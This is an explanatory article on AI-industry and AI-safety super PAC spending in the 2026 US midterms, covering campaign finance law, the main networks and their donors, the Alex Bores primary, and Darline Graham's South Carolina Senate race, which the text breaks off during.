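# Pro-AI super PAC money in the 2026 US midterms: the tilt toward Republicans and the $4.5 million behind Senator Darline Graham

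## How outside groups spend on US elections, and who the AI groups are

Groups that favor the artificial intelligence industry spent more than $29 million on candidates for Congress in the 2026 US midterm elections, about $18.5 million of it on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. These figures come from *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, a Newsweek article of 30 October (Rouhandeh, 2026). The groups spent by far the most, $4.5 million, supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She took the seat in July 2026 after the death of her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, and lost the election on 3 November.

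Pro-AI groups back candidates friendly to rapid AI development and light regulation. Opposing groups want stricter AI rules. Newsweek calls them AI-skeptic, and other trackers call them pro-safety. Most groups on both sides are super PACs or nonprofits tied to super PACs, and the law on each type determines how much the public can learn about the money.

### What a super PAC may and may not do

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It writes and buys its own advertising. Newsweek wrote that Graham had "received" the $4.5 million, which is common shorthand in election coverage, but the groups could not give the money to Graham's campaign, and the campaign had no lawful say in how they used it.

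Ordinary political action committees (PACs) face much tighter limits. An individual may give one at most $5,000 a year. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces the difference to two court rulings in 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that corporations and labor unions may spend their own money on election advertising independently of candidates. (The FEC is the Federal Election Commission, which collects and publishes campaign finance reports.) In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court then reasoned that if independent spending carries no risk of corruption, preventing corruption cannot justify a cap on donations to a group that only spends independently.

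The underlying argument dates to *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that an ad made without the candidate's involvement is worth less to the candidate and so is a less effective way to buy a favor. For example, a super PAC can run an ad that the candidate would never have approved, and the candidate still has to answer for it.

A super PAC may take any amount from individuals, companies, unions and other committees. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the exceptions, which include foreign nationals and federal contractors. If a group makes an ad in cooperation with a candidate, or at the candidate's suggestion, the law treats the ad as a contribution, which super PACs may not make. The Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* describes illegal coordination as common in both parties and notes that the FEC has never fined a super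 PAC for it. The center is a watchdog that campaigns for tighter rules, and "common" is its judgment.

Federal records list super PAC spending on a candidate as an independent expenditure. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures as a political party committee* defines this as spending on a communication that expressly urges the election or defeat of an identified federal candidate, without coordination. An ad that praises data centers without urging a vote for or against a candidate falls outside the definition. According to the FEC's *24-hour reports*, each entry names the candidate, office, election, amount, purpose and payee, and someone at the committee certifies under penalty of perjury that the spending was independent. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) also requires the committee to state whether the spending supports or opposes the candidate.

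That mark matters a good deal for any total by party. If a pro-AI group spends $1 million attacking a Democrat to help a Republican, the FEC's records will show $1 million under the Democrat's name, marked as opposition, and nothing under the Republican's. Using the same filings, one analyst may add up only the support, another may credit the attack to the Republican side, and a careless third may count it as money "on Democrats".

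Nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can accept unlimited donations without naming their donors, which is why their spending is called "dark money". They can make independent expenditures themselves or give to a super PAC, but elections cannot be their primary purpose. Lawyers often take this to mean that election spending must stay below half of a group's total. When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, so the people who funded the nonprofit remain undisclosed. Newsweek's $29 million figure excludes spending by these nonprofits.

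### When the spending becomes public

Super PACs file quick notices of large expenditures and regular reports that also list donations. The FEC's *Independent expenditures* gives the thresholds for the notices. The 2026 dates come from the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods*, its *2026 Quarterly reports* calendar and its *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)*.

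| Filing | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 48-hour notice | Independent expenditures totaling $10,000 or more on one race, up to 14 October | Second day after the ad first runs |
| 24-hour notice | Independent expenditures totaling $1,000 or more on one race, 15 October to 1 November | Day after the ad first runs |
| Third-quarter report | Donations and spending, 1 July to 30 September | 15 October |
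| Pre-general report | Donations and spending, 1 to 14 October | 22 October |
| Post-general report | Donations and spending, 15 October to 23 November | 3 December |

These dates apply to committees that file quarterly, but a PAC may choose to file monthly instead. A quarterly filer with no general-election activity between 1 and 14 October can skip the pre-general report, and its post-general report then covers the period from 1 October.

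The filing deadline for the notices is counted from the date an ad reaches the public, regardless of when the group pays for it. Media-tracking firms work from ad reservations, which are airtime booked in advance, so they can report a large purchase weeks before the matching FEC entry exists. The group may later cancel or change the booking.

The committee must report each expenditure again in its next regular report. Anyone who adds the notices to the regular reports without removing duplicates will count the same ad twice. Using only the third-quarter reports in late October leaves out everything after 30 September. Ads that first ran on 2 or 3 November had no notice and appear only in the December report.

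Super PACs disclose their donors much later than their ads. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported an example in mid-October. Building the Future, a new pro-data-center super PAC, had just spent $400,000 in support of Darline Graham, but its report covering the period to 30 September showed no donations, so the money must have arrived after that date. Under the filing schedule, a super PAC that raises its funds after 14 October can advertise until the vote and name its donors a month later.

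### The Fairshake model

The cryptocurrency industry had already shown how a single industry could use these rules when its super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, spending it to punish candidates who favor regulation the industry dislikes, and supporting allies or possible allies in both parties. Unspent money also has an effect, because a legislator who has watched a colleague lose may decide that the issue is not worth the risk.

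Fairshake built its reputation on two races. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost her Senate primary in California, and it opposed Sherrod Brown, the Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost his seat. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) credits the group with "a role" in Brown's defeat, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Both candidates had other reasons to lose, but the strategy can work without proof that the spending caused these defeats, as long as politicians believe it did.

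Hashim and Irwin recall that Fairshake courted donors from both parties and then alienated some of them with moves that looked partisan. They think the largest pro-AI network repeated this mistake.

### The Leading the Future network

Leading the Future, the largest pro-AI group, launched in August 2025 with a stated $100 million. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, called it a copy of the crypto approach from the first day. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had been one of the largest donors to the crypto super PAC Fairshake and became a founding backer of Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, was a Fairshake spokesman and had earlier worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, runs the conservative consulting firm Targeted Victory and was digital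 director for Republican Mitt Romney's campaign. Chris Lehane, head of global affairs at OpenAI, helped found the group.

The main committee raises money and passes some of it to a separate super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* found that each got $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, so these early transfers did not show the network's later tilt toward Republicans.

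Separate arms also let the same donors pay for opposite messages. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found a Think Big ad in Utah that praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement. In Texas, another ad from the AI super PACs promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

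The Leading the Future network has announced much higher fundraising totals than its filings show. According to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*, it reported raising $50.1 million in 2025 while announcing a total of more than $125 million. By April, the announced total had passed $140 million, and the main super PAC's filings had added $25 million, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The announced totals include money raised by affiliated groups, one of which, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) that does not have to name its donors.

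Pledges may explain another part of the gap. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, and Leading the Future had said they would give another $25 million in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to donate again and regretted that the super PAC had become a distraction for them. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had stated that no outside political group spoke for it.

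Stan puts Andreessen Horowitz's contribution at $50 million. With the Brockmans' $25 million, that makes $75 million, almost exactly what the main super PAC reported for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The launch publicity also named the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity, but on these figures one firm and one couple supplied nearly all of the committee's money. Relying on so few large donors makes the network fragile. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and an associate said that Conway, a major Democratic donor, regretted giving at all. The network still had more than $20 million in cash.

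Leading the Future's spending is harder to trace than its funding. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's reporting, mentions a watchdog's complaint that the group hid its real vendors by routing more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations.

The donors want a single federal AI law that overrides state laws, which lawyers call preemption. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) sets out the industry's argument that fifty sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. In 2025, the House passed a stronger measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, as part of a larger bill. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported the moratorium. The Senate removed it after opposition from both parties, and Leading the Future launched soon afterwards.

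### The Public First network

Public First was formed some months after Leading the Future to counter it. Former Representatives Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, lead the group, which is organized much like its rival. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans. A third super PAC, also called Public First, works with both parties and funds the other two PACs.

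Most of this network's money, however, is held by the nonprofit at its center, a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action. Carson said in April 2026 that it had more than $50 million in cash, while the network's three super PACs had reported less than $3 million between them at the end of March. Leading the Future's main super PAC reported about $51 million at the same date. The two sides therefore had similar sums available, but only Leading the Future had to name the donors behind most of its cash. That is a little awkward for Public First Action, which campaigns for transparency, though from AI developers rather than political donors.

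By 30 June the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Only $20 million of the total had a publicly known source, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) announced the gift on 12 February as support for public education about AI and for safeguards. The company gave another $20 million on 21 July. Its second announcement (Anthropic, 2026) stated that neither donation may be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate, a limit the February post had not spelled out.

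Anthropic's $40 million therefore does not belong in a count of money spent on candidates, and none of it should appear in the FEC's records of independent expenditures. But the restricted money can still help the group spend on elections, because using it for policy work frees other money for campaigns. Under the tax rules, a 501(c)(4) that spends more on education can also spend more on elections before they become its primary purpose. Outsiders cannot check how the group keeps the funds apart. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also personally given $1 million to the network, and a few of the company's employees have given to Defending Our Values.

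The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups, and describes all of it as an effort to elect sympathetic candidates. The total is a fair measure of how much AI money has entered politics, but it overstates support for the industry's position because it includes donors who are paying to defeat each other's candidates.

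Both networks say they want a federal framework, so their policies are closer in form than their advertising suggests. But they disagree about what Congress should put in it and what should happen to state laws in the meantime. Anthropic said in February that it expected Public First Action's priorities to include transparency requirements for the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group would oppose preemption unless Congress first enacts stronger safeguards than the states have. Hashim and Irwin describe Leading the Future's position as preemption without an equivalent federal standard. Leading the Future would dispute that, since its leaders say they want a national framework that protects users as well as jobs. A candidate who favors "one national standard" can be acceptable to either network, depending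 on the details.

### Groups outside the two networks

Several other organizations spend on the same issue, and totals for "AI money" differ partly because analysts count different groups. Meta, the owner of Facebook, funds its own super PACs. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, which opposes state AI bills, and a reported $65 million into two others, Forge the Future, which backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats. Innovation Council Action, backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose its targets. Because it is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, it does not have to disclose its donors publicly.

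The pro-safety side gained new groups over the summer and autumn. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future, won pledges in July totaling over $200,000 from staff at OpenAI, even though the company's president had helped fund Leading the Future. By mid-October the Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Another new group, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending.

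## The primaries: where pro-AI money went before July 2026

The Leading the Future network's first reported spending on a federal candidate came on 10 December 2025, when Think Big, its Democratic arm, spent $118,350 against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan. Two days later American Mission, its Republican arm, spent $235,000 in support of Chris Gober, a Texas lawyer. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, a ledger of FEC filings kept by a publication that covers AI politics, lists no spending by the network for or against any other candidate until February 2026.

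By early July the network had spent almost $25 million, nearly all of it on primaries, in which a party's voters choose their nominee for November.

### How the party balance formed

Transformer's ledger ends on 31 March. The table adds up the ledger's entries and takes the July figures from Citation Needed's *Networks*, another tracker based on FEC filings.

| Total by | Supporting Republicans | Supporting Democrats | Opposing Bores, a Democrat | Republican share of support |
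|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of January | $0.7 million | $0 | $0.7 million | 100% |
| End of February | $1.8 million | $2.2 million | $1.6 million | 44% |
| End of March | $3.2 million | $2.5 million | $2.4 million | 56% |
| Early July | $9.3 million | $7.2 million | $8.0 million | 56% |

Democrats briefly received more pro-AI money than Republicans in February because Think Big spent more than $2 million on two Illinois candidates in one month. Spending on Republican contests in Texas and Georgia reversed that in March. Support for each party then roughly tripled by July, but the split between them stayed the same, so the Republican share was about 13 points larger at the end of the primary season.

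That tilt is modest, and the campaign against Bores, a Democrat, accounts for it. Leading the Future gave its two arms equal funding, $5 million each in the first quarter of 2026 and $10 million each in the second, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. By early July, Think Big had spent about $15 million and American Mission about $9 million, but more than half of Think Big's spending went to attacking Bores. If Think Big had spent that $8 million promoting Democrats, the network would have tilted toward Democrats.

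The attack also left the two arms with different amounts to spend in the autumn. American Mission started 2026 with just under $5 million, according to the FEC's *PAC Table 3a*. Adding the $15 million in transfers and subtracting its spending leaves roughly $11 million at midsummer. From then until the election, the network spent a further $9.5 million supporting Republicans and $3.4 million supporting Democrats, based on the totals in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Most of the final tilt therefore came after the primaries. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June and could have given Think Big more, so the shortage of Democratic money was at least partly a choice.

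Spending outside the federal totals leaned further toward Republicans. Axios reported a $3 million first-quarter transfer to American Mission Florida, a state committee. In May the network endorsed 16 state legislators in eight states, all Republicans, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker of the filings. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, was to support the legislators with issue ads. It does not have to disclose how much it spends on these ads.

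### Safe seats, likely winners and ads about something else

The network usually started with a seat that one party nearly always wins in November. The primary effectively picks the member of Congress there, and a few hundred thousand dollars can pay for much of the advertising. Seats without an incumbent were especially attractive. Texas had many of them in 2026 because several members were retiring and Republicans had redrawn the map. The Texas Tribune found that American Mission was concentrating on these contests.

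The network then spent money in the primary of the party that held the seat, using its arm for that party. It spent nothing on Texas Democrats through mid-March, although it had promised to work with both parties.

American Mission also looked for likely winners. It stayed out of the first round in the Lubbock district, where businessman Tom Sell took 40% of the vote, more than double any rival's share. It then spent $579,000 on Sell, who won the runoff 66% to 34%. In the spring, Fox News reported a $2 million pledge for three Republican Senate candidates: Julia Letlow in Louisiana, Kurt Alme in Montana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. President Trump had endorsed all three, and Letlow and Hern were already the front-runners. Public First, the rival network in the AI fight, was also backing Hern, with $808,000.

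Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, described the aim to the Tribune as electing "kindred spirits". On this view, the network helps elect candidates to Congress who already agree with it rather than trying to convert others, and it would like those candidates to know it helped them.

Both networks largely avoided AI in their advertising, according to Wieder's June report in the Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*. Think Big praised Representative Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. American Mission promised Texans that Jessica Steinmann, who received about $511,000 in support, would "promote and advance American innovation", alongside messages about law enforcement and the cost of living. Particle's news summary, *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*, lists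 immigration, Trump and health care as the usual themes.

The network had good reasons to run ads about subjects other than AI. In an NBC News poll from March, 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. When Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance. But when an ally wins on Trump's endorsement or the price of medicine, the network can't claim that voters chose the ally's AI policy.

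Viewers had trouble seeing who was behind the ads, and the filings were of limited help. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid Lantern Production Consultants. Both firms had Nevada addresses. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) named both committees in a complaint about hidden vendors that it filed with the FEC in May.

### Gober, Fuller and Flint

Chris Gober was the clearest case. He had been chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC and was running for the seat in Texas' 10th district that Representative Michael McCaul was vacating to retire. American Mission spent $747,550 on the race between December and late January, and Gober won the March primary. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior", and the closest it came to mentioning AI was a reference to investing in Texas technology to "defeat China".

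AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, put American Mission's airtime for Gober at only about $372,000. That figure covers airing the ad, while the FEC figure covers everything the committee spent on the race. AdImpact still found that American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising on Gober's behalf. No other super PAC case from the spring better shows how prominent the network could be in a crowded primary, though its large share of the advertising doesn't prove that the ads decided the result.

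Clay Fuller ran in a Georgia special election to replace Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had left the House in January. Seventeen candidates from all parties ran together in the first round. Shawn Harris, a Democrat, came first, according to PBS NewsHour's *Live Results* (2026), and Fuller, the leading Republican, advanced to a runoff against him. The day after the first round, the pro-AI super PAC network promised $500,000 to support Fuller. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) quoted its ad: "Trump endorsed, Georgia proud. That's Clay Fuller." By 31 March the total had reached $686,580, according to American Mission's notice to the FEC.

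Fuller won on 7 April by 12 points. Trump had carried the district by 37, and reporters at Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, called the change the largest swing to the Democrats in any special election since 2024. The network had again waited for a first round to show which Republican to back, and by then that Republican seemed very likely to win. The margin gives no sign that the advertising helped Fuller much.

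In Montana's 1st district, American Mission spent about $877,000 on Aaron Flint, starting in April. Flint won 41,170 of roughly 82,200 votes, almost exactly half, in the four-way primary on 2 June, according to the Montana Secretary of State's official *2026 Statewide Primary Election Canvass* (2026). American Mission's spending was about $21 for each vote he received.

One of the losers, Al Olszewski, finished 30 points behind and blamed the money. "I got crushed," he told Wieder, adding that a grassroots candidate could not compete with it. But Trump had renewed his endorsement of Flint the evening before the vote, and Flint credited the endorsements of Trump and Representative Ryan Zinke, Drew (2026) reported in *Flint wins GOP nomination for western Montana's US House seat*. Trump and the network backed the same candidate, so we can't tell from the result how much Trump's support and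 the network's money each contributed.

The Georgia primary that Jim Kingston won outright in May is a slightly better test of the money's effect. Trump had not endorsed anyone there when Fox News reported the network's plans in April, and American Mission went on to spend at least $960,000. The money is more likely to have changed the result there than in Montana, but this is only one race.

### Illinois and the Bronx

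Think Big's first large expenditures supported two former members of Congress in Illinois. On 13 February it reported spending $1.1 million on digital advertising for Melissa Bean in the 8th district and the same amount for Jesse Jackson Jr. in the 2nd. Its notice to the FEC lists identical payments of $555,568. It eventually spent $1.14 million supporting Bean and $1.43 million supporting Jackson, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

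Bean, a former investment banker, won. She also had help from cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, credits that help with giving her the edge over Junaid Ahmed, a challenger from the left. Jackson, who was seeking to return to Congress after nearly 14 years away, lost. He had received more of the network's support than any other candidate of either party up to that point. The Public First network almost joined the race against Jackson. Its Democratic arm reported spending $1 million to oppose him, then amended every item to zero.

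Think Big made a safer choice in backing Representative Ritchie Torres of the Bronx, who faced a primary challenge from a progressive, Michael Blake. Torres had introduced a bill aimed at "unleashing AI innovation", which critics called too friendly to the industry. Think Big began on 22 May with $338,000, mostly for digital ads and text messages, and added $567,000 within a week, largely for radio and print. Its spending eventually totaled $1.12 million, and Torres won the primary. In June, Common Dreams pointed out that the network's three biggest beneficiaries, Jackson, Bean and Torres, were all Democrats.

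American Mission was helping to elect new Republicans, while Think Big was mostly protecting established Democrats or trying to return former ones to office. All nine Democrats the network had supported by 22 June were sitting or former members of Congress, including Ben McAdams in Utah and Joseph Morelle in upstate New York, who each received about $1 million. Ten of the eleven Republican House candidates with reported support had never served in the House.

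### The campaign against Alex Bores

The Bores race was the exception to nearly all of this. The network opposed him instead of supporting a rival, the race was competitive, and the ads were about AI.

The 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan and is safely Democratic. Its representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. Bores, a former data scientist at Palantir, entered the primary in October 2025. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires large AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents. Bores warned that the spending against him would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, Associated Press).

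Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores in large part because he had pushed for a stricter version of the law. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting rules and the penalties before the bill became law in December. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that the network supports the final version.

An early ad attacked such state laws as a "chaotic patchwork". Later ads attacked Bores' character, citing the $100,000 that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, had spent to help him in 2022. One included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the Public First network, responded with ads that presented the RAISE Act as the reason to elect him.

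The two committees' totals rose together until the last week. The dated figures come from the log in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

| Date in 2026 | Think Big, against Bores | Public First network, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | $2.4 million | $0.7 million |
| 31 May | $4.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 13 June | $6.8 million | $5.7 million |
| 19 June | $8.15 million | $8.3 million |
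| Final total | $8.2 million | about $13.1 million |

The two networks together spent $21.3 million. Other groups also spent money supporting Bores. You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, according to the NPR story *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026). Dream NYC spent at least $1.7 million, and its two largest donors were safety researchers, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Including these groups, Rogelberg (2026) counted about $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. City & State (2026) cites a Politico tally of around $18 million for him.

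More than twice as much tech money ended up supporting the candidate as opposing him, although reporters had first described him as the victim of a flood of it. Voters could not find out where much of that support came from, because Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million in the second quarter from the nonprofit Public First Action. Officially, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had paid for the ads, though headlines called the race a fight between the two companies.

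Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator. Lasher won 39.1% to 35.0%, according to the Associated Press count given in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. He had Nadler's backing and $10 million in advertising from a super PAC supported by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on new data centers. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

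NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the outcome one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. It's hard to see what the network gained in congressional votes, since it spent $8 million to replace one supporter of the RAISE Act with another. The spending may have been more useful as a warning, a tactic Fairshake had used. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians.

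Bores's defeat sent a less clear signal than the network must have wanted. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode AI, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks did make Bores nationally known, but the backlash also brought in $19 million of spending in his support, and nobody can separate the effect of that money from the effect of public annoyance. The early polls don't settle the matter either, because each side produced one that favored its own position. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that, after the first $1.95 million in attack ads, a Public First Action poll had Bores leading with 20% and a Leading the Future poll had him at 11%.

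Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, did not claim the defeat as a success when Axios asked about it. He said the group would keep supporting candidates who favor a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

### Why Republican primaries went better

In May, after candidates backed by the network won in Georgia and Kentucky, Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* concluded that the network had done better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones. By the end of June, the difference in results was small. CNBC counted 28 candidates the network had backed, of whom 25 had won, one, Jackson, had lost, and two had not yet faced voters. Eight of the nine Democrats had won.

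The record makes the network look more effective than it was in both parties, because it picked favorites. Incumbents usually win their primaries, as do Trump-endorsed candidates in Republican ones. The count of 28 also leaves out Bores, whom the network opposed. The difference between the parties is clearer from how hard and expensive the Democratic primaries were. Think Big lost its most heavily supported candidate and spent more than half its money on a fight that made its opponent famous.

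Public opinion is part of the explanation. In May, the network released a survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 60% of Republicans were positive about AI, compared with 52% of all respondents. The network promotes optimism about AI, so it has an interest in this result, but a Fox News poll that spring also found Republicans more favorable than Democrats and independents.

Trump probably mattered more. His administration, like the network, wanted a single federal AI framework, and his endorsement let American Mission campaign without mentioning technology. Think Big had no equivalent in Democratic primaries, where its donors were a liability. Bores called them "the very people funding Donald Trump", an attack that would have been of little use to a Republican opponent.

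The network's leaders present it as bipartisan. Zac Moffatt, Vlasto's co-leader, told Fox News that they wanted to build a "deep bench of pro-innovation leaders in Congress". The primary record partly supports the claim of bipartisanship, since 44% of the money spent supporting candidates went to Democrats, including some of the largest individual sums. But the state legislators the network endorsed were all Republicans, and the only candidate it spent money to defeat was a Democrat.

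### Lindsey Graham's primary

American Mission also supported Senator Lindsey Graham, who was seeking a fifth term in South Carolina. It spent $374,286, according to Citation Needed, which lists the money under both the primary and the general election. Graham largely fitted the pattern, as a sitting senator in a Republican state with one serious challenger. That challenger, businessman Mark Lynch, argued that Graham had drifted from Trump's movement, particularly over Iran. Graham won the primary on 9 June with roughly 59% of the vote to Lynch's 27%, Legis1 reported, avoiding a runoff.

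The sum was less than half of what American Mission had spent on Flint. Citation Needed lists it separately from the much larger amount the network spent on his sister, Darline, after his death in July.

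## Darline Graham's appointment and the special Republican primary, July and August 2026

Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina died of an aortic tear on 11 July 2026, a month after winning the Republican primary for another six-year term. Governor Henry McMaster could appoint someone to serve until January, but the state's Republicans had to hold another primary and then a runoff to choose a new nominee for the November ballot. PBS NewsHour noted that the runoff was the fourth time since June that Republicans had gone to the polls.

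McMaster appointed the senator's sister, Darline Graham (Darline Graham Nordone in some coverage), who took the oath on 14 July. President Trump had urged her appointment, according to AdImpact's *South Carolina Senate Special Primary Ad Analysis*. Graham had worked for the state for 30 years, the last seven as head of its agency for the blind, and had never run for office.

Few people expected Graham to seek the full term. A person familiar with McMaster's thinking told the Associated Press that the governor had never contemplated her doing so, according to ABC News' *MAGA Inc. spends $827,000 to back Darline Graham on final day* (2026). Trump then encouraged her to run and endorsed her at the same time. In *Meet the Senate Republican Candidates* (2026), a program from the state's public broadcaster, SCETV, Graham cited Trump's phone call as one of her reasons for running.

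Graham therefore had almost no voting record, on AI or anything else, for interest groups to judge. They could go by her brother's record, Trump's endorsement and her own promises. States Newsroom's *Is the primary job of SC's US senator to support Trump* (2026) reported her clearest promise, made in her first debate, that she was "100% behind" the president's agenda. That was useful to the Leading the Future network because both it and Trump's administration wanted a single federal framework for AI.

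### Data centers in the first debates

Ten Republicans were on the ballot for the special primary on 11 August, and five of them met for a televised debate in Columbia on 3 August. Data centers were one of the few issues they disagreed on, according to Powell (2026), who covered the debate for the local news site FITSNews.

"I think we need to build data centers here," Graham said. She added that technology companies should build the power plants to supply them, so that household bills would not rise. She also said the country had to stay competitive with China. Representative Russell Fry, whose district includes Myrtle Beach, answered that communities shouldn't be forced to take data centers they didn't want. Mark Sanford, a former governor, called his own answer "bifurcated".

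Graham skipped the second debate the next evening, citing possible Senate votes. Fry said there that she had called for "unfettered data centers" without local control, and called that "unacceptable". Powell's account of the first debate doesn't include "unfettered" or any similar word. Fry exaggerated her position, but his criticism about local control had some basis. In the remarks Powell quotes, Graham set a condition about who should pay for the electricity but didn't mention who should decide where to build.

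*Energy politics prominent in big South Carolina Senate primary* (Portuondo, 2026) describes Fry's attack as part of a plan by Fry and businessman Mark Lynch to copy progressives who had used energy issues to beat candidates backed by their party's establishment. Lynch accused Representative Ralph Norman of bringing a Silfab solar factory to his area. Norman replied that the governor had supported the factory.

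Neither issue was a leading theme of the television advertising. AdImpact found that 59% of the broadcast ads in the special primary were about Trump, and that the other top themes were immigration, the national debt and inflation. One ad from a pro-Graham super PAC used AI-generated content to attack Fry as "rejected by President Trump".

### The first round

The candidates and their allies had spent $4.7 million on ads by the day before the vote, after less than a month of campaigning. That made the race the most expensive special primary in South Carolina's history. The table lists AdImpact's figures for the five leading candidates.

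| Candidate | Ads by the campaign | Ads by outside groups in support |
|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham | $494,000 | $1.3 million |
| Russell Fry | $450,000 | $1.1 million |
| Mark Sanford | $882,000 | None listed |
| Ralph Norman | $242,000 | None listed |
| Mark Lynch | $227,000 | $9,000 |

Graham's own campaign could afford very little, and $442,000 of its $494,000 was for ads coordinated with the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign arm for Senate races. The outside money came from Security is Strength ($806,000) and Palmetto Action ($484,000), two super PACs that had supported her brother. AdImpact listed no pro-AI group among her supporters at this stage.

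Most of the advertising for Graham seems to have come in the last week. Before the first debate, her campaign had booked only $19,457 of television time on its own, and an allied super PAC had booked $258,643, according to *U.S. Senate Contenders Make Their Closing Pitches in Final GOP Debate* (Powell, 2026). These figures come from a political strategist and cover only television, so they aren't directly comparable with AdImpact's.

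With 82% of ballots counted, Graham had 33% and Norman 24%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Darline Graham Nordone, Ralph Norman advance to runoff in Senate race* (2026). Neither could reach a majority, so they advanced to a runoff two weeks later. Norman had beaten Fry with about a sixth of the advertising. He was already well known across the state because he had finished third in the governor's race in June. He also belonged to the Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line House conservatives.

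### The runoff debate

Graham and Norman debated once, on 18 August in Newberry. One of the moderators pointed out that several South Carolina counties, including Newberry, had passed or were considering moratoriums on data centers because of worries about the power grid, water and utility bills. He added that the Trump administration saw data centers as a national security priority, and asked Graham how she would balance the two.

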